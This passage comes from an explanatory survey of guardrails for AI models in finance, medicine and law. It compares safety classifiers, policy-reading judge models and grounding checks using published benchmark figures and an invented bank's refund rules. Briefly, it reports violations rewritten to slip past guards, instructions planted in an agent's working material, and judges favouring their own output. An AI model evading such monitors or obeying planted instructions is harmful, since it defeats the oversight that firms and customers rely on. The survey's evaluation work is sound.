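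| AEGIS (permissive) | 17%, 22% | 11%, 12% | 0.5%, 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10%, 35% | 2%, 25% | 0.0%, 32.8% |

With default prompts, the guards rarely flagged ordinary queries, but they missed 78% to 93% of unsafe inputs. The expanded prompt substantially changed only ShieldGemma's results: it then caught 35% of unsafe inputs and flagged 33% of ordinary queries. Flagging a third of all messages at random would have done nearly as well. The study's figures imply that ShieldGemma with this prompt flagged only about 12% of the safe inputs from the red-teaming events. Those inputs included attack fragments and off-topic questions, whereas the ordinary queries were all about finance. ShieldGemma was probably reacting to the topic of financial advice without distinguishing proper questions from improper ones.

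Llama Guard 3's flags were correct 91% of the time on inputs but 47% of the time on outputs, because 57% of the inputs were unsafe, compared with only 11% of the outputs.

Almost every set-up missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a well-known stock fund, though the expanded ShieldGemma caught it. Every set-up missed a request for documents showing how to keep a compliance failure out of a quarterly disclosure.

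### Why a longer list did not help

Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a guard to the taxonomy in its training data. The prompt can describe a new category, but a paragraph of description doesn't outweigh the thousands of examples from which the guard learned to classify content as unsafe. This fits the small effect of the expanded prompts on Llama Guard 3 and AEGIS, and is compatible with Meta's earlier success on OpenAI's categories, which were close to those Llama Guard had been trained on.

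This can't be the whole explanation, because the guards also did badly on social media headline risk, which mostly falls within the subjects they were built to cover. Llama Guard 3's developers reported an F1 of 94 on their own test set, but it scored 34 on this category. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that definitions vary but don't think this accounts for most of the drop. Some of it may be because the guards are set to flag content cautiously. On general safety benchmarks, *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured miss rates of 35% for Llama Guard 3 and 50% for ShieldGemma 9B, with false-block rates of 5% and 4%. Those miss rates are high, but far lower than the guards' miss rates in finance.

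The Bloomberg experiment changed only the prompt. Testing the explanation properly requires changing the training data and checking whether the misses go away, as later studies have done.

### Policies from several domains

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested many more guards, including commercial services, on a synthetic data set. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance and law but not medicine. The finance sources included a FINRA oversight report and a US Treasury review. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule, and a second prompt turned each text into an acceptable one on the same topic. The table shows 11 of the 19 guards tested.

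| Guard | Finance: violations caught | Finance: F1 | Law: violations caught | Law: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86% | 90 | 74% | 80 |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | 77% | 87 | 64% | 76 |
| AEGIS, defensive | 61% | 75 | 36% | 52 |
| AEGIS, permissive | 32% | 48 | 16% | 26 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 83% | 65 | 87% | 62 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | 50 | 49% | 44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 59 | 66% | 57 |
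| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 53% | 64 | 33% | 46 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 9% | 17 | 5% | 9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1% | 2 | 2% | 3 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0% | 0 | 0% | 1 |

Azure's result is unsurprising because its four categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a bank that buys such a service gets protection only from those.

Because half the texts are violations, the two finance figures also give a rough false-block rate. With *c* for the share of violations caught and *f* for the false-block rate, F1 on an evenly split test is 2*c* / (1 + *c* + *f*). Solving for *f* gives about 4% for Granite Guardian 3B and 1% for WildGuard, but about 74% for Llama Guard 2. For Llama Guard 3 it is 49%, the same as its share of violations caught, so it did no better than chance on these texts. Kang and colleagues conclude that guards generally err towards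 missing violations rather than blocking acceptable text, but this is not true of every guard in finance.

Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.2% of Bloomberg's ordinary queries but about half of the acceptable finance texts in this set, because those texts closely resemble violations. A vendor's false-block rate is therefore of little use to a bank unless it knows what kind of harmless text the rate was measured on.

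A guard that scores well on plain text may also fail against deliberate evasion. Kang and colleagues took finance violations that five leading guards had all caught, then altered them to avoid detection. WildGuard missed 4% of the altered versions, and Granite Guardian 5B missed 84%.

### Guards trained for finance, medicine and law

Changing the training data helps. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard for all three fields in *ExpGuard*, a study by the Korean university KAIST and the bank KakaoBank. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had a language model write harmful requests around each one. One request is for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A general guard may classify this as harmless, but in finance a haircut is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is about hiding risk.

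On Choi and colleagues' test set, their guard's F1 scores for judging an assistant's responses were 97 in finance, 86 in medicine and 92 in law. WildGuard scored 82, 63 and 83 on the same responses. When Choi and colleagues retrained their guard without the specialised examples, its overall F1 for users' prompts fell from 93 to 85, about the same as WildGuard's 84, which supports Bloomberg's explanation. For responses it fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, so most of the advantage there must have come from something else, perhaps the larger set of general examples.

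The older guards do surprisingly well on this test. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 88 on financial responses, against 19 on Bloomberg's outputs. Most of the test's harmful examples are requests, in technical language, for help with fraud and other wrongdoing, or responses that comply with those requests. Bloomberg's list includes personal data, irrelevance and plain investment advice, much of which is harmless outside a regulated firm. Co-authors who work in banking checked the finance labels, but no experts checked the other labels. The test examples also came from the same process as the training data.

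In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba Cloud used a large model to extract prohibited conduct from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents and group it into 35 types of violation, which three senior experts then revised. The model wrote violating queries for each type and paired each query with a similar but acceptable one. For example, it paired "How to fabricate financial statements" with a question about how to identify fabricated ones. The team trained the guard model on these examples, then on queries that the guard model generated itself, giving the highest reward for queries that it classified correctly about half the time.

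The table gives F1 scores on 1,020 Chinese examples that three financial experts had labelled.

| Model | Users' queries | Assistants' responses |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3-8B, the model it started from | 17 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 24 | 29 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 36 | 73 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 11 | 19 |

The result for responses is more impressive than the one for queries. Violations made up 73% of the queries in this test, so a guard that flagged every query would have scored an F1 of 84. Only 31% of the responses were violations, so flagging them all would have scored 47. Even so, a guard with an F1 of 85 on the responses could wrongly block as many as 15% of the acceptable ones, far more than a bank could accept. Qwen3Guard's two settings differ only in how they treat controversial content, yet their scores on responses are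 54 points apart.

Dou and colleagues also adapted the guard to ten policy documents from new sources without any human-labelled examples, and report that F1 rose from 68 to 94. All 100 test queries were violations, so those scores mean the guard caught 52 before adaptation and 88 after. The test can't show whether it also began to flag acceptable queries more often.

Specialised training may reduce general coverage. On general safety benchmarks, FinGuard scored 81 on queries and 82 on responses, slightly above its starting model but below the 87 and 86 that Qwen3Guard scored on its strict setting. ExpGuard, whose training data included many general examples, matched WildGuard on these benchmarks. A bank could run a general guard alongside a specialised one, or send each input to whichever guard suits it best. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) studies the second approach.

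Firms can also train a guard on their own cases. In *Fence* (2026), small models trained on synthetic data detected prompt injection and off-topic questions in a firm's internal financial applications more accurately and at lower cost than prompted language models. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a retail bank's assistant that checks inputs with an in-house model trained on labelled violations, including harmful language, privacy breaches and politically sensitive content.

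Evidence from 2026 on general guards is mixed. In *SafePro* (2026), a test of unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work, Qwen3Guard detected 10.9% of the instructions, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which reads a policy supplied at run time, detected 50.5%. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries, while wrongly blocking 6.4% and 1.3% of harmless clinical ones. But ShieldGemma's larger 9B version had an F1 of only 39 on the medical prompts in Choi and colleagues' test, where technical terms disguise the harm. Medical benchmarks evidently vary greatly in how hard their violations are to recognise.

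### Facts outside the text

Some violations can't be detected from the text alone. *MedGuardBench* (2026) gives the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with kidney disease or on the blood thinner warfarin. If the conversation doesn't mention the patient's condition, a guard that receives only the conversation can't distinguish these cases, so it will either miss the dangerous one or block the safe one. The check also needs the patient's record.

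Safety classifiers can have a similar problem with an AI agent's actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of violations in a curated set but only 54% of malicious instructions planted in an agent's working material. Its false-block rate was similar in both tests, at 9% and 10%. The paper attributes the gap to the classifier's categories, which were written for harmful content and only partly cover breaches of the rules for an agent's actions.

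None of these guards, as their developers tested them, could catch the invented bank's false promise, because recognising it requires the account history. FinGuard, for instance, receives only the customer's query, the assistant's response and the list of violations, so more labelled examples can't make up for the missing history.

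## Language models that judge an answer against a written policy

A guard trained on labelled examples has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing a rule means retraining the guard, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. A model judge is a language model that takes the policy text and an answer as input and decides whether the answer complies. If the invented bank shortens the wait for a second refund from twelve months to six, it edits one line of the judge's prompt. The judge's verdicts should then change to match, but in several tests from 2026, verdicts often did not follow changes in the policy.

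Any capable chat model can act as a judge, and some developers train models for the job. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download in two sizes, is based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, the smaller DynaGuard applies rules that its user writes. This flexibility can require a lot of computing power. In some launches before October 2025, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning.

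### One judgement, step by step

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy prompt with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples of borderline cases. It advises avoiding words such as "generally" and stating which rule takes precedence in a conflict and when to escalate. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best, although the model gives reasonable results with about 10,000.

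The bank's four clauses fit easily, but they need one addition. The first three govern refunds and not statements about refunds, so the bank adds that telling a customer a fee qualifies when it doesn't is also a violation. The judge then receives the policy, the customer's message, the account record and the assistant's answer, "Your $35 fee qualifies for a refund." A sound judgement has three steps:

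1. Select the relevant clauses. The answer concerns a refund, so the clauses on frequency, amount and who asked all apply. The clause on investment advice does not.
2. Compare each one with the facts. The fee is under $50 and the account holder asked, but her last refund was seven months ago and the policy requires twelve.
3. Give a verdict and cite the clause: violation, clause 1.

The application can block the answer based on the verdict, and a compliance officer can use the clause number to see which rule the assistant broke.

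If the account record is missing, the judge should answer that it can't decide clause 1, so that the bank looks up the record or escalates. A judge that can answer only yes or no has to guess. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) let their model answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", but N/A is used both when a rule doesn't apply and when the text leaves it undecided. The bank would need to tell these cases apart, because it can ignore the investment clause here but not an undecided clause 1. Pitis and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the rule applies.

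### Turning documents into rules

A firm's rules are often scattered across documents that nobody wrote for a judge model to use. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built a pipeline that extracts rules from design documents and code. A model finds the sentences that state a rule and sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable inputs and outputs. Another model checks the result, and the pipeline adds examples from the documents and writes the judge's prompt. A security engineer then approves the prompt, rejects it or asks for changes. Kholkar and Ahuja tried the pipeline on two internal business applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre.

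Kholkar and Ahuja compared the extracted rules with policies that security engineers had written. The table gives the share of the engineers' rules that each model found.

| Model | Human resources | Security operations |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 53.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 405B | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 2.8% |

A judge can't enforce a rule that isn't in its prompt, so even the best of these results would leave nearly half the rules unchecked. Kholkar and Ahuja report that the engineers deployed both policies after minimal changes, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The scoring may have failed to match rules that the model phrased differently, or the reviewers may have overlooked missing rules, which are harder to spot than mistakes in the rules on the page. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well find more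 rules.

With the finished prompts, GPT-4o classified 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs correctly for human resources. For security operations, the figures were 70% and 68%. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this good enough for a first check that passes doubtful cases to people. Their accuracy figures don't separate missed violations from false blocks, so a bank couldn't use them to work out how many cases its staff would have to read.

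### One prompt, one call per rule, or an agent

A judge with the whole policy in its prompt can check an answer against every rule in one call. But OpenAI found that each additional policy causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal OpenAI test that counted a text as correct only if the model's verdicts were right under every policy in the prompt. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was right on 46.3% of texts, gpt-5-thinking on 43.2%, and the general model that gpt-oss-safeguard is based on was right on 32.5%.

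A score that requires the judge to be right about every rule falls quickly as the number of rules grows, even for a good judge. If a judge is right about each rule 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every rule right in 61% of cases with 16 rules and 37% of cases with 33.

The bank could instead ask the judge about one rule per call. Each verdict then applies to a known clause, and the other clauses can't affect it. But 30 rules take 30 calls, and a judge given only clause 1 can't apply an exception written elsewhere. For example, if the bank decides that it will refund mistaken fees at any time, whoever prepares the calls has to include that exception in the call for clause 1.

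An agent can fetch the account record itself, or write code to do the comparison. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, which reads the log of what another agent proposes to do. A language model plans the check, using similar past cases as a guide, and writes code that the system then runs. One test used an agent that answers questions from intensive-care records, where physicians, nurses and administrators may each see only some of the databases. If an administrator asked for a patient's laboratory results, the code would deny the request because administrators have no access to the laboratory database. GuardAgent was right in over 98% of 316 such cases, and in over 83% of 200 web tasks with rules such as needing a driving licence to rent a car.

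Only the execution of the code is deterministic, although Xiang and colleagues describe the method as following the rules deterministically. The model may write different code for the same request, or faulty code that runs without an error. For a rule as stable as the bank's twelve months, a programmer can write the comparison once and test it. Having the model generate the code makes more sense where rules and systems change often.

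A firm with many policies also has to choose which ones the judge reads. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, trained a judge to choose policies from short descriptions of their scope before reading the chosen ones in full. During reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which its choice included the right policy rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%. The average number of policies it retrieved also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2, which by itself makes it easier to include the right one. Selection did improve the final verdicts. The full system had an average F1 of 88.2 on six tests of agent safety, against 85.8 for a version trained without selection.

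### How well judges apply a whole policy

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, wrote policies for 1,000 conversations with a chatbot in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with a policy at each of three levels:

- Level 0 has about 16 rules that a judge can assess separately. Some are relevant to the conversation, while others only share its topic.
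- Level 1 adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. It has about 29 rules.
- Level 2 rewrites the policy in the terms of an invented framework, so the judge has to learn the concepts from the prompt. It has about 33 rules.

The judge must list every rule the chatbot broke and no others. The average is between 5.5 and 6.8 broken rules per conversation. The table shows the percentage of conversations for which each model got the whole list right when given the full policy in one prompt. The first ten are frontier models, the most capable general models at the time, and the last two are guards.

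| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4 | 30.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2 | 31.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9 | 24.8 | 10.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 6.1 |
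| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

These scores leave out conversations that a model refused to assess, which came to 7.9% for GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since.

The models judged individual rules more accurately than the table suggests. GPT-5.5's rate of disagreement with the reference labels implies about 0.6 wrong verdicts per conversation at level 0, about one at level 1, and two to three at level 2. It therefore judged roughly 96% of individual rules correctly at levels 0 and 1.

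The accuracy of the labels also limits how high a judge can score. Three models voted on each label, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels in it and removed the disputed cases. If 1% of the remaining labels were wrong, a perfect judge would match the full list at level 2 only about 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how trained people perform on the same task. Because most of the conversations contain violations, the test shows little about how often a judge would block an acceptable answer.

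Zhang and colleagues also had six models judge one rule at a time and combined the verdicts into a list. Three of the guards can judge only one rule at a time.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
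| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard rose from 2% to 42% at level 1. GPT-5.5 also improved at level 1, but it lost six points at level 0 and gained nothing at level 2. In these calls, the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, so the judge no longer had to find the exceptions. Much of the improvement at level 1 may come from that preparation, and a bank would have to do the same before it could expect a similar gain.

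At level 0, models commonly matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the chatbot was endorsing or rejecting the idea. At level 1, most models made more errors on exceptions than on any other kind of rule. Often a model applied an exception because of one phrase that seemed to trigger it, and overlooked context that ruled it out. At the bank, a judge might waive the twelve-month rule because the customer wrote "I think this was your mistake", even though the records show that the bank charged the fee correctly.

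More reasoning helps with complicated policies. GPT-5.5's highest and lowest reasoning settings scored about the same at level 0, but the highest scored 5.5 points more at level 1 and 14.5 points more at level 2, on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, software that lets a model work through a task in steps, raised its average share of exact matches from 38.0% to 40.4% on a subset of the cases.

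### Making judges fast enough

In *ADAGUARD*, a study from the bank Capital One, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to write out its reasoning only for policies it rates as difficult, to reduce the delay that reasoning causes. The table gives the average F1 on six test sets and the average time per message.

| Judge and setting | F1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.3 | 2.6 |
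| AdaGuard, reasoning on difficult policies | 90.3 | 7.5 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 89.7 | 11.6 |
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 83.3 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 83.9 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0 | 63.0 |

Selective reasoning took about a third less time than constant reasoning and was no less accurate. But a firm that turned reasoning off would lose only one point of F1 and get its verdicts almost three times as fast. More reasoning effort made gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts worse, but it improved GPT-5.5's verdicts on complicated policies. A bank therefore has to test the reasoning setting on its own policy. AdaGuard judges only what users write, so it would not catch the assistant's false promise.

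*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) presents the Latent Policy Guardrail, a model that reasons without writing out its reasoning. It computes ten internal vectors, trained to carry the same information as another model's written reasoning, and then writes only the verdict and the numbers of the broken rules. On two tests it averaged 84.5% accuracy in 0.75 seconds, while a model of the same size that reasons in words averaged 71.1% in 8.4 seconds. Nearly all of its lead over DynaGuard-8B came from one test, where it scored 96.9% after training on similar examples, compared with DynaGuard's 81.7%. On the other test, a harder version of the DynaBench test set that accompanies DynaGuard, it scored 72.2% and DynaGuard scored 71.8%.

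Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, went further by removing generated text entirely. Their small model reads the policy and the proposed action and directly scores each possible label. It reached 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases and took about 58 milliseconds per verdict (the paper gives this figure as a mean in one place and a median in another). A comparable model that generates its verdict as text reached 93.4% and took almost nine times as long. A full review with Jev-Guard takes about 240 milliseconds, because the model first picks one of 73 policies from a tree and also decides separately whether to permit the action. Accuracy varied greatly by subject and was only 39% on a separate set of 107 cases about HIPAA.

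Pitis and colleagues sped up rule-by-rule judging with a model that processes the conversation once and reuses that work to assess each rule in a separate branch. On one high-end graphics processor, it checked 1,000 rules against a text of about 4,000 tokens in 1.81 seconds. The branches have no access to one another, so the order and number of rules can't affect a verdict. An exception in one rule also can't affect the verdict on another unless someone writes both into the same question.

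### Whether the verdict follows from the policy

A judge that applies the policy should keep its verdict when the rules are reordered and change it when the relevant rule is removed. Li and colleagues tested both. Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. A small Qwen model that reasons before answering kept its overall accuracy, but about one in ten of its verdicts varied with the order of the rules.

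Li and colleagues then took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B gave that verdict in 36% of cases and still reported a violation in the rest. The reasoning Qwen model was correct in 82%. Li and colleagues were promoting a competitor to DynaGuard, but the experiment is simple enough for any firm to repeat with its own judge and policy.

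The wording of a policy also matters. When Pitis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite DynaBench's rules as yes-or-no questions, a large Gemma model's F1 fell from 92 to 81. The rewriting may have changed the meaning of some rules as well as their wording, and a bank that rephrases its policy for a judge model runs the same risk.

Hu and colleagues edited rules without retraining their model, as policy-reading judges are supposed to allow. In one case they cut the time an agent could keep data from 90 days to 30. The model has two outputs, and one of them still gave "compliant" for all six actions that the new limit prohibited. The other switched to "unsafe" for those six, but it also gave "unsafe" for six actions that kept data for a lawful 14 days. The bank's change from twelve months to six is the same kind of edit, so the bank should run the same cases under both versions before relying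 on the new one. These should include a customer whose last refund was seven months ago, because the two versions should give that customer different verdicts.

Rules from areas a model wasn't trained on are harder still. Pitis and colleagues trained their model on examples from two European regulations and an American rule for brokers, and it correctly judged 88.8% of new cases under those rules. On HIPAA and payment-card rules, which were not in its training, it correctly judged 77.7%. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell, from 83.9% to 75.5%, even though it had no special training for either set, so part of the drop must come from the difficulty of the cases. Both sets of cases were synthetic.

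### Explanations, shared mistakes and remedies

Model judges can give reasons for their verdicts, which appeals to firms that have to justify a block to a customer or regulator. But unlike a logical proof, an explanation doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from the policy. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning directly, and warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues rewarded their judge for choosing the right policy and reaching the right verdict, but not for a correct rationale. OpenAI's guide recommends asking for the decision first and a brief justification afterwards, but the justification may not match the reasoning that produced the decision. A bank can test a cited clause by deleting it from the policy and running the judge again. If the verdict stays the same and no other clause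 forbids the answer, the citation doesn't explain the verdict.

A judge may also be too lenient towards text like its own, because language models tend to favour their own output when grading. Researchers have measured this mainly by having models judge the quality of text such as summaries, so the size of any bias in compliance checks is unclear.

Even an impartial judge can repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Suppose the assistant reads "once in any twelve months" as "once per calendar year", and the customer's last refund was in the previous calendar year but less than twelve months ago. If the same model acts as the judge, it may well misread the clause the same way and approve the answer.

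The usual remedy is to use several judges from different developers. If three judges each miss 20% of violations and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses about 10%, but it still misses 20% if they all miss the same violations. Pitis and colleagues had two models from different families label their training data, and another model settled disagreements. In a small audit, these labels matched the human majority on 88.4% of items, compared with 73.9% for labels from the model that generated the examples. The gain could come from the extra votes, the different families, or both.

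Judging each rule separately removes the effects of rule order and shows which rule the answer broke, provided that each call includes the relevant exceptions. Firms can also calibrate a judge by adjusting its prompt, threshold or training until its verdicts match labels from their own compliance staff. With enough labels, a firm may not need a judge that reads the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

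Pitis and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment on 50 real phone calls to verify insurance benefits. Without training for the task, their model did no better than one that always answered "yes". After training on 2,000 synthetic records, with real calls used to choose the best version, the larger models judged 83% to 87% of the rules correctly. They still missed 19% to 26% of the violations, usually with high confidence, so sending only the doubtful verdicts to a person would catch few of these misses. Pitis and colleagues recommend such models for monitoring and escalation, but not as the only means of enforcement.

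## Checking an answer against its source documents

A grounding check tests whether source documents, such as a fee schedule or a patient's record, support an answer's claims. Firms often supply those documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a library for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. RAG reduces false statements but doesn't eliminate them. In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) had seven models respond to 300 prompts and asked people to compare the claims in the responses with a reference text. They found that 25% of claims contradicted the reference when the models answered from memory, 13% when they had passages from the web, and 6% when they had a clean source text. Researchers call such claims hallucinations, and many also use the word for claims that the source doesn't mention.

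### One answer, claim by claim

Suppose a customer asks the invented bank how overdraft refunds work, and the assistant replies: "We can refund an overdraft fee of up to $50. We do this whenever the account holder asks. The money arrives within three working days." The second sentence drops a condition, because the bank refunds at most one fee in any twelve months. A grounding check has four steps:

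1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense alone. "We do this" becomes "the bank refunds an overdraft fee".
2. Search the documents that this customer may see for passages that bear on each claim.
3. Decide whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or are silent.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

| Claim | Passage in the bank's policy | Verdict |
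|---|---|---|
| The bank can refund an overdraft fee | The three refund clauses | Supported |
| The refund is at most $50 | "Refund no more than $50" | Supported |
| The bank refunds a fee whenever the account holder asks | "at most once in any twelve months"; "only when the account holder asks" | Contradicted |
| The money arrives within three working days | None | Silent |

The third verdict depends on the search finding both passages. The clause "only when the account holder asks" makes a request necessary for a refund, but not sufficient. If the search returns that clause alone, the correct verdict is "silent", but a checker that relies on similar wording may return "supported".

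The simplest score is the share of supported claims, here two out of four. RefChecker can also count support as 1, silence as 0 and contradiction as −1, for an average of 0.25. Under its strictest rule, a single contradicted claim makes the whole answer contradicted. Averages are useful for comparing models, but a bank deciding whether to send an answer needs something closer to the strict rule, because an answer with twenty supported claims and one dropped condition would still average 0.90.

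### Comparing claims with a source

Language researchers call the third step natural language inference. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, which correspond to the three verdicts above.

*MiniCheck* (2024) argues that earlier checkers struggled when a claim contained several facts or drew on several sentences of a document. To train a better one, its developers had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when read together, then write documents that contained both sentences or only one. The resulting model scores a claim against a document, and a score above 0.5 normally counts as support. Contradiction and silence both count as "unsupported". With *M*(*D*, *c*) equal to 1 if document *D* supports claim *c* and 0 if it doesn't,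 the verdict over several documents is

max*_D_* *M*(*D*, *c*)

so one supporting document is enough.

On ten sets of human-labelled claims, the largest version averaged 74.7% and GPT-4 averaged 75.3%. The score is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more than 400-fold difference in cost matters to a bank that wants to check every answer. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes up to 205 checks.

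RefChecker extracts claims as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (refund, has maximum, $50), and labels each one. In tests with seven checkers, labelling triplets scored about 10 points higher on average than judging the whole answer, and labelling sentences scored about 5 points higher. *MiniCheck*, however, found no consistent gain from splitting sentences into smaller facts, which made checking two to four times as expensive. Both results support checking a long answer in pieces, but they differ on how small the pieces should be. Smaller pieces may still help the search find the right passage.

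Triplets also have no natural place for a condition. If a correct sentence says that the bank refunds one overdraft fee in twelve months, and the check reduces it to (bank, refunds, overdraft fee), the check has dropped the limit on refunds.

### Comparing answers with one another

Without a source, a check can compare an answer with other answers the same model gives to the same question. Facts the model learned well in training should recur, while invented details tend to vary.

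In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) generated 20 more answers for each original answer and asked a model whether each one supported a given sentence from the original. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If five of the 20 answers don't support the sentence and the rest do, it scores 0.25. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to individual facts.

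Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The semantic entropy is then

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability that an answer has meaning *c*, and the sum runs over all the groups. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can stand in for *p*(*c*).

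Suppose the bank asks its assistant ten times how often it refunds overdraft fees. Six answers mean once in any twelve months, three mean once per calendar year, and one means no limit. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The bank could set an entropy threshold above which the assistant declines to answer or escalates the question.

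Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, without giving the models any source passages. On average, a correct answer had lower entropy than an incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, the figure was 69%.

Both methods measure whether answers are consistent, which doesn't establish that they are true. If the assistant misreads the refund rule as "once per calendar year" in all ten answers, they fall into one group and the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address errors a model makes consistently. *SAC3* (2023) tries to expose such errors by also rewording the question and consulting a second model. In its example, one model answered that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 19, while another correctly answered that it is prime.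 This works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake. For the bank's refund rule, comparing the answer with the written policy is cheaper and more reliable.

### From a score to a block

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a grounding filter as part of its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the filter gives each finished answer one score for grounding in the source and another for relevance to the customer's question. A firm using the filter sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score. If both minimums are 0.7, the filter blocks an answer that scores 0.65 for grounding, however relevant it is, and the customer receives a standard message instead. The firm can also have the filter report low scores without blocking, which is a sensible way to test a threshold on real traffic.

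In one of AWS's examples, the source gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the answer gives it as the card's transaction charge. The answer is relevant but ungrounded, because it attaches a real figure to the wrong fee. A check that only searched the source for the number would have passed the answer.

AWS suggests a high threshold for customer-facing finance applications, though this blocks more answers. Staff can't tell from the score alone which sentence was wrong. Microsoft's filter has a slower mode that explains which passages it flagged. Microsoft recommends this mode for development and a quick yes-or-no mode for live use.

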